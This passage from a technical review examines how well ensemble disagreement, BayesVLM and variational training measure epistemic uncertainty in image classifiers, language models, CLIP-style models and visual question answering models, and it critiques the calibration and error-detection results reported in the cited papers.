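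When disagreement is small, mutual information is roughly proportional to the variance among members, so the expected size of the effect is easy to estimate. Averaging twelve networks into each member divides that variance by 12. The measured variance is also, on average, only half of the underlying variance with two members, compared with 23/24 of it with 24 members. Together, these effects reduce the measured disagreement by a factor of 23. Changing the number of members therefore changes the score even if epistemic uncertainty stays the same, so a comparison across model sizes should keep the number of members fixed.

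A single wide network may do something similar internally. Its last layer adds up contributions from many units. If groups of these units behave like separate classifiers, the network's output is already an average and doesn't show how much the groups disagree. Kirsch hypothesizes that this happens and calls it implicit ensembling.

To look for it, he trained ten-member ensembles of simple networks of increasing width on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. As width increased, the members disagreed less, but their disagreement separated unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones slightly better. Smaller disagreement scores can therefore rank inputs just as well or better. As in the random feature example, an engineer who moved to wider networks would have to refit the alarm threshold.

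Wider networks might disagree less simply because they learn more similar functions, so shrinking disagreement alone does not establish implicit ensembling. Kirsch therefore tried to reverse the averaging by extracting several sub-models from one trained network and treating them as ensemble members. For example, if a network's score for "dog" is a sum over a thousand units, separate sets of those units can each produce their own score, and these scores can differ widely even when the full network is confident.

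The extracted sub-models recovered some disagreement. This supports the hypothesis only weakly, because the method searches for sub-models that differ, and their differences may have little to do with epistemic uncertainty. It is also unclear whether the recovered disagreement is useful, since Kirsch's results with large pretrained vision models were mixed on ImageNet-v2, a newly collected test set for ImageNet classifiers.

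### When disagreement ranks inputs backwards

Ranking can also fail, despite the reassuring MNIST result. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) varied network width and the amount of training data together, using ten-member ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout on simple networks with two hidden layers. They expected epistemic uncertainty to fall with more data, rise with more parameters, and be higher on unfamiliar inputs.

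On MNIST, uncertainty fell with more data, as expected, but it also fell with more parameters, when it should have risen. On CIFAR-10, neither expectation held consistently. Large networks trained on few images had low epistemic uncertainty, though they should have had the most. Fellaji and Pennerath call this the "epistemic uncertainty hole". In ten ResNet-18s trained on fewer than about a thousand CIFAR-10 images, they also found that uncertainty rose as data were added and was about the same for right and wrong answers.

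Rügamer (2026) showed in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* that extra parameters can widen the posterior over weights without widening the spread of predictions, because many weight settings compute the same function. It is therefore doubtful that networks with more parameters should show more disagreement, and a drop in disagreement as networks grow is not necessarily a fault.

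Failure to recognise unfamiliar inputs is a more serious problem. Fellaji and Pennerath used epistemic uncertainty to separate SVHN's house numbers from CIFAR-10's photographs. The AUROC fell below 0.5 for large networks trained on little data and for small networks trained on a lot of data, so the house numbers tended to get lower uncertainty than photographs like those the networks had trained on. Changing the detection threshold cannot correct this reversed ranking. Detection worked well for large networks trained on a lot of data.

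A fine-tuned VLM has many parameters and often few fine-tuning examples, the conditions that were risky in Fellaji and Pennerath's experiments. The comparison is loose, though, because their networks had no pretraining and had to learn everything from the few images they were trained on.

In a follow-up, *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) attributed the problem to poor approximation of the posterior, not to the use of mutual information to measure uncertainty. They added a term called conflictual loss to the training of ensembles and reported that this made epistemic uncertainty depend on data and model size as expected, without harming accuracy or calibration.

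### Adding a posterior around each member

If the approximation is at fault, a natural remedy is to make it more Bayesian. A deep ensemble finds several solutions but represents each by a single setting of the weights. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested whether also modeling the posterior around each solution helps.

They trained each network 30 times and built ensembles of up to 20 members. The tasks were image classification on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes), judging the sentiment of sentences, and predicting a property of molecules. For the posterior around each member, they tried three methods:

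- a Laplace approximation of the last layer
- a version of it that a further network reshapes into a more flexible distribution
- SWAG, which continues training and fits a Gaussian to the weights it passes through.

They also included SWA, which uses only the average of those weights. Comparing SWAG with SWA shows whether the Gaussian itself helps.

The table gives each method's average rank, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), by the log probability it assigned to the right answers on ordinary test data.

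| Members | Plain ensemble | SWA | SWAG | Last-layer Laplace | Reshaped Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

Modelling the posterior helped greatly with one or two members. From ten members on, plain ensembles were best, and SWA ranked above SWAG, so adding the Gaussian made the results worse. Too few posterior samples cannot explain this, because results stopped improving at 200 samples. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, narrowing the distributions around the members usually improved the predictions, which suggests that the original distributions were too wide for use in an ensemble.

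The Bayesian versions kept a small advantage on unfamiliar data even in large ensembles, but they predicted worse on ordinary data. The results therefore support using a Bayesian method when memory allows only one or two copies of a network, as may be the case for a VLM. They are weak evidence about the exact posterior, since all three methods approximate it crudely.

### Scaling up image classifiers

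In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) repeated the test of network size with EfficientNets, a family of image classifiers, ranging from 4 million to 41 million parameters. They trained ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout models on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, leaving out three of the ten classes to use as unfamiliar inputs. As the networks grew, epistemic uncertainty shrank, and its share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%. Accuracy and the detection of unfamiliar inputs improved.

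Some of the fall in the epistemic share follows from arithmetic. Suppose four of five members give "cat" a probability of 100% for a photograph, and the fifth gives "cat" and "dog" 50% each. The epistemic share of the total entropy is then 57%. If the fifth member gives "dog" only 1%, the share drops to 22%, although the other four predictions are unchanged. Christensen and colleagues proved that, for two classes, no set of five predictions with the same total entropy as either example has a larger epistemic share. They conjecture that a similar limit applies with more classes.

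Larger networks make more of these very confident predictions, so their epistemic share tends to fall even if what they have learned stays the same. Adding members to the ensemble relaxes the limit. If 19 of 20 members are certain and one gives "dog" a probability of 1%, the epistemic share is 35%. Christensen and colleagues do not claim that very confident predictions account for the whole decline, but their effect makes the share a poor measure of an ensemble's reliability.

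The ranking results are more informative, and they fit the theory poorly. The aleatoric part often detected unfamiliar inputs better than the epistemic part, even though this is the epistemic part's main purpose. This agrees with Abe and colleagues' finding that the uncertainty of individual networks already contains much of the information, and extends it to classes absent from training.

### Evidence from language models

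In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo ran the largest test so far. They used several families of public language models, including Pythia and Qwen, and trained a family of small character-level models. In some families the members differed only in their random seeds, while the Qwen ensembles paired similar-sized models from two generations. They tested on text from August 2026 to reduce overlap with the training data.

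They measured disagreement by how much the ensemble's loss falls below the average loss of its members. This spread shrank as a power of the number of parameters, N:

spread ∝ N^(−γ), with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20

For the public models, γ was between 0.118 and 0.200, so ten times as many parameters reduced disagreement by 24% to 37%. This is slow compared with the hundredfold drop in the random feature example. Disagreement was higher on specialised material such as chess games, chemical notation and computer-checked proofs, but it also declined there roughly as a power of model size.

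In the character-level models, more training data had little effect on disagreement after an initial phase of training. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that uncertainty follows regular trends with data size for image classifiers, but stays flat for a language model fine-tuned on increasing amounts of data. When more data barely changes an uncertainty estimate, it is hard to interpret that estimate as the part of uncertainty that more data would reduce.

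Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also estimated the errors that all members share, which cannot be measured from disagreement. They took the ensemble's loss and subtracted the loss that even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. The shared error fell by roughly 42% to 53% for each tenfold increase in the size of the public models, faster than disagreement did. Disagreement therefore makes up a growing fraction of the error that better models could remove, even as it shrinks.

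This fraction can grow slowly. If disagreement accounted for 10% of the removable error in a Pythia ensemble, the fitted rates imply that it would account for about 12% after a tenfold increase in size. Estimating the fraction also requires knowing the loss of a perfect predictor, which nobody knows exactly, though measuring the decline in disagreement does not.

For a monitor, it matters more whether disagreement is high where the predictions are wrong. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this by measuring how far the members' predictions were from those of a reference model, such as the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. In the larger public models, disagreement predicted this distance better than a single model's entropy did. This is the best evidence here that disagreement becomes more useful with scale, but the test misses any mistake that the reference model shares with the ensemble.

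The results are also relevant to Abe and colleagues' question of whether to train an ensemble or a larger network. With equal budgets, most ensembles still had a higher loss than a single larger model. The gap generally narrowed with size, and some ensembles had a lower loss on specialised data. Extrapolating the fitted trends suggests that ensembles will eventually have a lower loss on ordinary text too. This assumes that the members are trained separately from the start, which few developers of large VLMs could afford. Members that share most of their training disagree much less.

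## Tests of a Bayesian approximation added to trained image-text matching models

Most work on the uncertainty of models like CLIP starts from a single trained model to avoid the computation a deep ensemble requires. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026), which derives uncertainty estimates for CLIP and SigLIP this way, describes competing methods as "computationally prohibitive" on such models. *FUSE* (2026) trains small add-on networks that turn CLIP's outputs into probability distributions. In *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models*, Baumann, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced BayesVLM, which needs no further training. It estimates how much the weights in CLIP's last layers could change without fitting the training data noticeably worse, then calculates the resulting uncertainty in each answer.

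### From weights to class probabilities

CLIP's image encoder ends in a projection matrix P, which turns the features φ(x) into the image's vector, g = Pφ(x). The text encoder ends in a matrix Q, which produces the caption's vector h. CLIP scores the pair by the cosine similarity of g and h, multiplied by a learned constant t. BayesVLM treats all weights before P and Q as exactly known. In the smallest CLIP model that Baumann and colleagues tested, P and Q hold about 655,000 of the roughly 151 million weights, less than half a percent.

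The first step is a Laplace approximation, which fits one Gaussian around the trained P and another around the trained Q. A full table of the second derivatives of the loss that set their widths would fill over 1.6 terabytes. BayesVLM therefore approximates the table for each matrix by a Kronecker product of two small matrices, A and B. A records which features the encoder commonly produces on training data, and B records how sensitive the loss is to changes in the resulting vector. The covariance of P is then

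Ã⁻¹ ⊗ B̃⁻¹, where Ã = √τ A + √λ I and B̃ = √τ B + √λ I

Here λ is the strength of the prior, and τ, the pseudo-data count, sets how much the training data count relative to it.

Since g is linear in P, it also has a Gaussian distribution. Its mean is the ordinary CLIP vector, and its covariance is

(φ(x)ᵀ Ã⁻¹ φ(x)) × B̃⁻¹

The matrix B̃⁻¹ is the same for every image, and only the scalar multiplying it varies. This scalar is large when the image's features point in directions that were rare in the training data. It is the counterpart of r²(x), the Gaussian process variance in random feature regression. An unfamiliar image gets a low value if the encoder gives it features that were common in the training data.

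Next, BayesVLM converts the distributions of g and h into a mean and variance for their cosine similarity S. It uses only the mean μ and variance σ² of each coordinate. With N_g = Σᵢ (μ²_g,i + σ²_g,i) and N_h defined in the same way, the formulas are

E[S] ≈ Σᵢ μ_g,i μ_h,i / √(N_g N_h)

Var[S] ≈ Σᵢ (σ²_g,i μ²_h,i + σ²_h,i μ²_g,i + σ²_g,i σ²_h,i) / (N_g N_h)

The last step computes the class probabilities:

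softmax( t E[S] / √(1 + (π/8) t² Var[S]) )

Suppose t = 100 and two captions have expected similarities of 0.30 and 0.28 with a photograph. If uncertainty is ignored, the first caption gets a probability of 88%. If both similarities have a standard deviation of 0.01, the square root is 1.18 and the probability drops to 84%. With a standard deviation of 0.02, it drops to 78%.

The square root has the same role as the T in temperature scaling. If every image and caption had the same uncertainty, BayesVLM would be equivalent to temperature scaling. BayesVLM could improve on temperature scaling by lowering confidence more for some images and captions than for others.

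### What independence between image and text costs

CLIP's loss compares each image with every caption in its batch, so the training examples are not independent, although Bayesian models usually assume they are. BayesVLM handles this by splitting the loss into two classification problems. In the first, the model chooses the right caption for each image while the caption vectors stay fixed. In the second, it chooses the right image for each caption. BayesVLM derives the posterior over P from the first problem and the posterior over Q from the second, with no correlation between them.

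Both Gaussians are still centred on weights that CLIP learned jointly, so the average prediction keeps the alignment between images and text. But BayesVLM cannot represent errors in P that errors in Q would offset. For example, rotating all image vectors and all caption vectors together leaves every similarity unchanged. When P and Q are independent, though, their rotations no longer cancel, and each adds to the uncertainty about S.

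Baumann and colleagues estimated that the second derivatives linking P to Q, which BayesVLM ignores, are about 0.37 times as large as the ones it keeps. They used a rougher estimate of curvature than the method itself uses. In a toy case with two weights, each with a second derivative of 1, and a cross term of 0.37, the exact variance of the weights' sum is 1.46 and that of their difference is 3.17. Ignoring the cross term gives 2 for both, which overstates the first variance by 37% and understates the second by 37%. Tuning τ can correct the average level of uncertainty, but not errors that go in opposite directions.

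### Calibration on seven data sets

The main test used OpenCLIP ViT-B-32, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, a set of 400 million image-text pairs from the web. Baumann and colleagues estimated A and B from 327,680 of these pairs. They then had the model classify images from seven data sets without training it on them. Flowers-102, Food-101, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain ordinary photographs. ImageNet-R has drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, UCF101 has human actions, and SUN397 has scenes.

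The tests compared BayesVLM with plain CLIP, with temperature scaling, and with test-time augmentation, which combines predictions for 64 crops of each image. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points.

| Data set | Plain CLIP | Temperature scaling | Test-time augmentation | BayesVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 6.59 | 5.51 | 9.63 | 4.22 |
| Food-101 | 3.91 | 4.74 | 4.18 | 1.69 |
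| CIFAR-10 | 1.45 | 1.88 | 2.02 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.31 | 3.07 | 5.27 | 1.92 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.20 | 4.80 | 2.88 | 1.78 |
| UCF101 | 11.52 | 3.61 | 11.75 | 3.57 |
| SUN397 | 8.71 | 2.67 | 9.92 | 2.06 |
| Average | 6.24 | 3.75 | 6.52 | 2.28 |

BayesVLM has the lowest ECE on every data set, though its lead over temperature scaling on UCF101 is negligible. Its accuracy is within half a percentage point of plain CLIP's except on UCF101, where BayesVLM reaches 61.4% and CLIP 59.8%.

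BayesVLM and temperature scaling both have an average log loss of 1.02, against 1.09 for plain CLIP. Log loss penalises a model according to how little probability it gave the right answer. Small calibration errors barely change it, so this tie is consistent with the difference in ECE. For example, a model that answers yes-or-no questions with 74% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time has a log loss only 0.004 higher than if its confidence were 70%. The tie does mean that BayesVLM's advantage over a single fitted temperature is limited to a few points of ECE, a measure that is sensitive to the choice of bins.

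The error bars are also questionable. On all seven data sets, the error bars for BayesVLM's accuracy are the size expected from a test set of 10,000 images, while those for plain CLIP are the size expected from about 6,150 images on Flowers-102 and 3,780 on UCF101. Either the error bars are wrong or the methods were not tested on the same images.

The advantage shrinks with larger or different models. On OpenCLIP ViT-L-14, the average ECE was 2.80 for BayesVLM and 3.13 for temperature scaling, but temperature scaling did better on UCF101 (3.40 against 5.37) and SUN397 (1.48 against 3.89). SigLIP was already fairly well calibrated, with an average ECE of 3.82. BayesVLM lowered this to 3.54 but made calibration worse on four of the seven data sets.

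BayesVLM increased running time by only 4.7% for the small CLIP model and 0.35% for a much larger one. Test-time augmentation needed nearly 80 times the computation of plain CLIP.

### Epistemic uncertainty or fitted smoothing?

Part of BayesVLM's gain must come from lowering an overconfident model's confidence on all inputs. Temperature scaling does only this, so its gain roughly indicates the size of that part. On UCF101, temperature scaling reduces the ECE by 7.91 points and BayesVLM reduces it by 7.95. Averaged over the seven data sets, temperature scaling achieves 63% of BayesVLM's reduction. On ImageNet-R, it achieves only 0.40 of 3.42 points, so differences in BayesVLM's uncertainty between inputs could explain much more of the gain there.

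Like temperature scaling, BayesVLM has a fitted setting, τ. Baumann and colleagues tried a range of values for τ and kept the one with the lowest log loss on 1,097 ImageNet validation images. They also fitted the temperature on ImageNet validation data, so labelled examples determined how much each method lowered confidence.

The chosen τ is far smaller than Bayes' rule would call for. A and B together represent the curvature from 327,680 training pairs, so τ would have to be about 1,220 to account for all 400 million. The appendix gives 10 as the best value for this model but elsewhere says 4 was used. With either value, the posterior is as wide as if CLIP had trained on less than 1% of its data. Counting all the data would make the posterior much narrower and bring the predictions close to plain CLIP's. BayesVLM's uncertainty may still be higher for the images where it should be, but its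 overall level comes from tuning τ on ImageNet.

The results depend on this tuning more than Baumann and colleagues suggest when they call the method robust to τ. As they raised τ from 1 to 9, the ECE rose from 0.85 to 2.81 on Food-101 and from 2.58 to 5.29 on CIFAR-100, moving towards plain CLIP's values. At τ = 3 and τ = 5, the CIFAR-100 figures were 4.31 and 4.82, both worse than temperature scaling's 3.07. These figures seem inconsistent with the 1.92 in the main results, supposedly at τ = 4, so some other setting probably changed between the two experiments.

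An experiment with ProLIP, a model trained from the start to output a distribution for each image and caption, also suggests that BayesVLM's similarity formula acts as general smoothing. Adding the formula lowered ProLIP's ECE on the four data sets where it had been above 3 points and raised it on the three where it had been about 1 point or less. General smoothing would have the same effect, because it reduces overconfidence but worsens calibration that is already good.

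The best evidence that BayesVLM does more than lower confidence uniformly comes from Food-101 and CIFAR-10. The temperature that worked well on UCF101 made calibration worse on both, presumably because it lowered confidence too much. BayesVLM improved calibration on all three datasets, so it seems to have lowered confidence by different amounts on different data. Baumann and colleagues did not report a direct test of this, which would shuffle the estimated variances among images, keeping their average the same, and measure how much calibration worsens.

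The approximation was also tested without the original training data, which are unavailable for many commercial models. The curvature was estimated from CC12M, another collection of web images and captions, instead of LAION-400M. The average ECE hardly changed. ECE fell on five data sets and stayed about the same on UCF101, but on SUN397 it rose from 2.06 to 3.89, above the 2.67 achieved with temperature scaling.

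Poor substitute data can make calibration much worse, however. When Baumann and colleagues heavily blurred the LAION images before estimating the curvature, the ECE on unblurred ImageNet-R images rose from 1.7 to 12.2. Accuracy stayed at about 75%, so checking accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. BayesVLM probably lowered its confidence too far because the sharp images differed from the blurred ones.

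### Unfamiliar images and the choice of new training data

An appendix reports mixed results for BayesVLM under distribution shift, which should favour it over temperature scaling because a fixed temperature cannot respond to unfamiliar inputs. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketches, BayesVLM was clearly better calibrated, with an ECE of 8 points against 13 for temperature scaling and 16 for plain CLIP. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong, temperature scaling had the lowest ECE, at 18 points against 23 for BayesVLM and 33 for plain CLIP. Its log loss was also lower than BayesVLM's (3.22 against 3.36).

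Baumann and colleagues write that BayesVLM shows no signs of underestimating epistemic uncertainty on these data sets. This is hard to accept for ImageNet-A, where the model was right only 27% of the time. If the ECE comes mostly from overconfidence, its average confidence was around 50%. The photographs in ImageNet-A show familiar kinds of objects, often small or off-centre, and the encoder may give them features that look ordinary. A posterior over only the last layer probably would not widen in that case.

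Active learning tests the epistemic part more directly. It involves choosing which labelled images to use for fine-tuning, and a good measure of epistemic uncertainty should help identify images that teach the model something new. Baumann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's projection layer for one style of image, such as clip art, with examples from a pool of several styles. They chose the examples using two rules based on BayesVLM. BALD selects images with high mutual information between the answer and the weights, and EPIG selects images expected to most reduce uncertainty about the target images.

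BALD and EPIG generally did better than choosing at random or by plain CLIP's entropy. The strongest competing rule found the target images with the highest entropy and then chose the labelled images most similar to them. It was as accurate as BALD and EPIG on product photographs and sketches, but EPIG consistently had a lower log loss. This difference is hard to attribute to smoothing, unlike BayesVLM's calibration gains, because lowering confidence everywhere would barely change which images seem most uncertain. However, EPIG had an extra advantage because Baumann and colleagues tuned two of its settings for low log loss on validation images from the target style, and the simpler rules had no such settings.

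### Predicting errors directly

Better calibration doesn't guarantee better error detection. Two other groups have tested how well BayesVLM detects errors, each using it as a baseline for a method designed for that purpose.

Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025), in *ViLU*, trained a small network to predict whether CLIP's answer is wrong, using labelled images marked by whether CLIP classified them correctly. The network receives the image's vector, the vector of the caption CLIP chose, and a weighted mixture of all the candidate captions' vectors. The mixture lets it detect when another caption would fit almost as well.

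*Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Haghighat and colleagues, 2025) estimates uncertainty by comparing images with other images. The method compresses CLIP's image vectors to 128 dimensions and fits a Gaussian to the vectors of each class's labelled training images. If CLIP classifies a photograph as a husky, the method measures how typical the photograph is of huskies compared with other classes, then averages the result with CLIP's confidence. These Gaussians describe the variation among images of a class, so they are not a posterior over weights.

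The table shows the AUROC for detecting errors made by the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. Softmax confidence is the probability that plain CLIP assigns to its chosen answer.

| Tested by | Score | ImageNet | Flowers-102 | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lafon and colleagues | Softmax confidence | 0.808 | 0.866 | 0.864 |
| | BayesVLM | 0.815 | 0.873 | 0.878 |
| | ViLU | 0.895 | 0.987 | 0.948 |
| Lin and colleagues | Softmax confidence | 0.807 | 0.863 | 0.871 |
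| | BayesVLM | 0.794 | 0.857 | 0.861 |
| | Class-wise Gaussians | 0.875 | 0.976 | 0.926 |

Both groups found BayesVLM within about 0.015 of plain softmax confidence on these data sets, but they disagree about which is better. The disagreement is much larger on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images that CLIP classifies with 36% accuracy. Lafon and colleagues report 0.743 for BayesVLM and 0.641 for softmax confidence, while Lin and colleagues report 0.615 for BayesVLM and 0.633 for softmax confidence. The softmax figures nearly match, so the difference probably comes from how each group ran BayesVLM. They may have used different outputs as the uncertainty score, or different trained weights. Baumann and colleagues built the method on OpenCLIP's weights, whereas Lin and colleagues used OpenAI's.

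Lin and colleagues also report that BayesVLM does much worse than softmax confidence on SigLIP. That comparison deserves little weight because their softmax results for SigLIP on ImageNet, Flowers-102 and Food-101 are identical to those for a CLIP model, which looks like a copying error.

Methods that use labelled images are much better at detecting wrong answers. In Lafon and colleagues' tests on 13 data sets, a threshold that accepted 95% of CLIP's right answers also accepted, on average, 71% of its wrong answers with softmax confidence, about 65% with BayesVLM and about 30% with ViLU. On EuroSAT, the class-wise Gaussians reached an AUROC of 0.964.

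The comparison is uneven because BayesVLM uses no labelled images from the task. When Lafon and colleagues trained ViLU only on CC12M's web images and captions and applied it to 12 other data sets, it let through 68.6% of wrong answers, against 70.5% for softmax confidence. By their figures, BayesVLM would let through about 65% on the same 12. BayesVLM may therefore be the better choice without labels from the task, if their results for it hold up. Relying on BayesVLM alone is hard to justify when labels are available. The class-wise Gaussians, for example, outperformed the other methods on ImageNet with only ten labelled images per class.

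Labelled images help less when the test images are of a different kind. Lin and colleagues fitted their Gaussians to ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-A, where the AUROC was 0.688, compared with 0.761 for softmax confidence. In the supplement to *ViLU*, a version trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on sketches failed to flag 73% of wrong answers, compared with 71% for softmax confidence. Further training on five labelled sketches per class reduced the 73% to 54%.

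## Tests of variational training and ensembles in visual question answering

Variational training can learn a posterior during fine-tuning, whereas BayesVLM adds one to a model that is already trained. Wieczorek and colleagues fine-tuned ViLT and BEiT-3 this way, an approach they call Variational VQA, and compared it with Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles on the same questions. They judged the methods mainly by selective prediction, as *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2022) had proposed for this task.

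### How IVON learns a mean and a variance

In Variational VQA, the learned distribution q is a Gaussian with a separate mean m and variance v for each weight and no correlations between weights. Early methods followed the gradient of the variational objective directly, but they did not scale to larger networks. A later method worked on ImageNet but had to square each training example's gradient separately, which roughly doubled the computation. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) introduced the optimiser IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), which avoids that step.

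IVON draws a set of weights w from the current Gaussian and computes the gradient ĝ of the loss on a batch of examples. It then estimates how sharply the loss curves along each weight:

ĥ = ĝ × (w − m) / v

For a single weight with loss ½c(w − a)², the curvature is c and the gradient is c(w − a). Averaged over draws of w, ĥ equals exactly c. Individual estimates are very noisy, so IVON keeps a running average h and uses it to update both the mean and the variance:

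m ← m − α(ḡ + δm) / (h + δ)

v = 1 / (λ(h + δ))

Here α is the learning rate, ḡ is a running average of gradients, and λ sets how much the data count. The weight decay δ pulls weights towards zero and acts as the prior. A weight moves in small steps and gets a small variance where the loss curves sharply. AdamW, the standard optimiser for transformers, also keeps running averages to set its step sizes, so IVON needs little extra computation. Training on VQAv2 with IVON took 0.8% longer than with AdamW for ViLT and 4.2% longer for BEiT-3 large.

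The variances depend partly on the starting value of h, which Wieczorek and colleagues had to tune. For BEiT-3 they used 0.5, with λ = 500,000, so every weight began with a standard deviation of 0.002. At each step, h keeps 99.995% of its old value, so about 14% of the starting value remains after ten passes through the training data (about 39,000 steps). If the loss hardly curves along a weight, this remainder largely determines the weight's variance, which then reflects the tuning choice more than the data. BayesVLM's τ has a similar problem.

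IVON had already done well on single-modality networks. Shen and colleagues used it to train a 773-million-parameter language model from scratch and got slightly better predictions than with AdamW. On CIFAR-10, a single IVON network had a log loss of 0.219, better than dropout's 0.242 but worse than the 0.198 of a five-member deep ensemble. Combining five IVON networks lowered the log loss to 0.179 but raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.029, which can happen when the members are already well calibrated.

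### Subtracting the standard deviation

Wieczorek and colleagues measure calibration using μ, the top answer's average probability over the 64 draws of weights, as the model's confidence. To decide whether the model should abstain, they use a more cautious score, μ − σ, where σ is the standard deviation of that answer's 64 probabilities.

Suppose the average confidence is 0.95 on two questions, with a standard deviation of 0.01 on the first and 0.10 on the second. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average gives scores of 0.94 and 0.85, so a threshold of 0.90 accepts only the first. A threshold on the average alone would treat both questions the same.

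For BEiT-3 large on VQAv2, subtracting σ raised coverage at 1% risk from 36.00% to 37.05%. The gain is probably this small because σ is largely predictable from μ. An earlier version of the paper plots the two against each other and finds a pattern like that of a biased coin, for which σ = √(μ(1 − μ)). If every question lay exactly on that curve, subtracting σ would not change the ranking of answers with confidence above 50%, so any improvement in that ranking has to come from questions that lie off the curve.

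### The comparison with dropout and ensembles

Each ensemble in this comparison has three members, all fine-tuned with AdamW from the same pretrained model, so the members are probably less diverse than those of a deep ensemble trained from scratch. In BEiT-3, "dropout" means randomly skipping whole branches of the network, not single units. The table gives the results for BEiT-3 large, with accuracy and coverage in percent.

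| Data set | Method | Passes per question | Accuracy | ECE | C@0.5% | C@1% | C@5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | AdamW | 1 | 78.59 | 0.039 | 21.63 | 32.15 | 63.19 |
| | Dropout | 64 | 78.41 | 0.018 | 25.28 | 34.52 | 63.00 |
| | Ensemble | 3 | 79.45 | 0.020 | 26.50 | 36.95 | 66.25 |
| | Variational | 64 | 78.89 | 0.018 | 28.13 | 37.05 | 64.68 |
| NLVR2 | AdamW | 1 | 88.34 | 0.041 | 16.53 | 41.14 | 78.53 |
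| | Dropout | 64 | 88.11 | 0.017 | 33.21 | 44.69 | 76.99 |
| | Ensemble | 3 | 89.61 | 0.009 | 41.52 | 53.21 | 83.75 |
| | Variational | 64 | 89.26 | 0.029 | 32.89 | 49.24 | 82.11 |

At 1% risk, the AdamW model can answer 3,215 out of 10,000 VQAv2 questions, dropout 3,452, the ensemble 3,695 and the variational model 3,705. Comparing the three uncertainty methods by ECE alone would show almost no difference between them. Dropout and variational training have the same ECE, yet variational training answers 253 more questions.

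All four are far from ideal. A score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would let the model answer roughly 7,900 questions, about as many as it gets right. Variational training closes only about a tenth of the gap between AdamW and this ideal, and at 1% risk the model still withholds more than half of its right answers.

The best method depends on how many errors the user can accept. At 5% risk, the ensemble answers 157 more questions per 10,000 than the variational model, but at 0.5% risk it answers 163 fewer. At 1%, the difference of ten questions is negligible. The ranking also reverses under effective reliability, which gives up to 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −c for a wrong answer, with the abstention threshold set on validation data. With c = 50, the ensemble scores 30.5 and the variational model 29.6. With c = 100, the ensemble scores 19.8 and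 the variational model 23.2.

The variational model's advantage at low risk comes mostly from subtracting σ. Without the subtraction, its coverage at 0.5% risk is 27.09%, barely above the ensemble's 26.50%, and at 1% risk the ensemble leads by almost a percentage point. Wieczorek and colleagues describe the subtraction only for variational training and for dropout, which did not systematically benefit from it, so the ensemble's score was probably a plain average. Subtracting the standard deviation of the ensemble's three members might have improved its coverage too.

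Variational training's lead over the ensemble also shrinks as the models get better. At 1% risk, the lead is 7.4 points for ViLT, 1.0 for BEiT-3 base and 0.1 for BEiT-3 large. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the variational ViLT also benefited from dropout at test time. Still, these results give no reason to expect variational training to beat ensembles on larger models.

On NLVR2, the ensemble did best at all three risk levels for BEiT-3 base and BEiT-3 large. Wieczorek and colleagues suggest that the data set's small size makes the low-risk figures unreliable, since a few confident errors can change them a lot. Noise is a less convincing explanation at 5% risk, where the ensemble of BEiT-3 base models covered 63.3% of questions and the single variational model covered 57.2%. Combining three variational models didn't beat the ordinary ensemble on NLVR2 either. For BEiT-3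 large at 1% risk, the combined variational models covered 52.2% of questions and the ordinary ensemble covered 53.2%. This fits Jordahn and colleagues' finding that a posterior around each member adds little once an ensemble has several members.

Coverage at risk uses a threshold chosen from the test answers, but this matters little on familiar data. When Wieczorek and colleagues set the threshold for 1% risk on validation questions, BEiT-3 large's error rate on the VQAv2 test questions was about 1.2% with each of AdamW, dropout and variational training.

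### How much of the gain comes from the posterior?

A variational model can also run once, with every weight set to its mean. It then takes no longer than a model trained with AdamW, but there is no disagreement between samples to measure. For BEiT-3 large on VQAv2, this raised coverage at 1% risk from AdamW's 32.15% to 35.35%, about two-thirds of the gain with sampling, so most of the benefit there came from finding better weights rather than from averaging over a posterior. Shen and colleagues suspect that variational training favours flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights do little harm. For BEiT-3 large on NLVR2, however, sampling was essential, because the mean weights gave much lower coverage at 1% risk than AdamW (31.07% against 41.14%).

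Vector scaling is a simple correction that adjusts each answer's score separately, so unlike temperature scaling it can change which questions the model is most confident about. It lowered the AdamW model's ECE from 0.039 to 0.016 and raised its coverage at 1% risk to 34.52%, a gain nearly half as large as the one from variational training. It helped the variational model less, raising its coverage to 37.79%.

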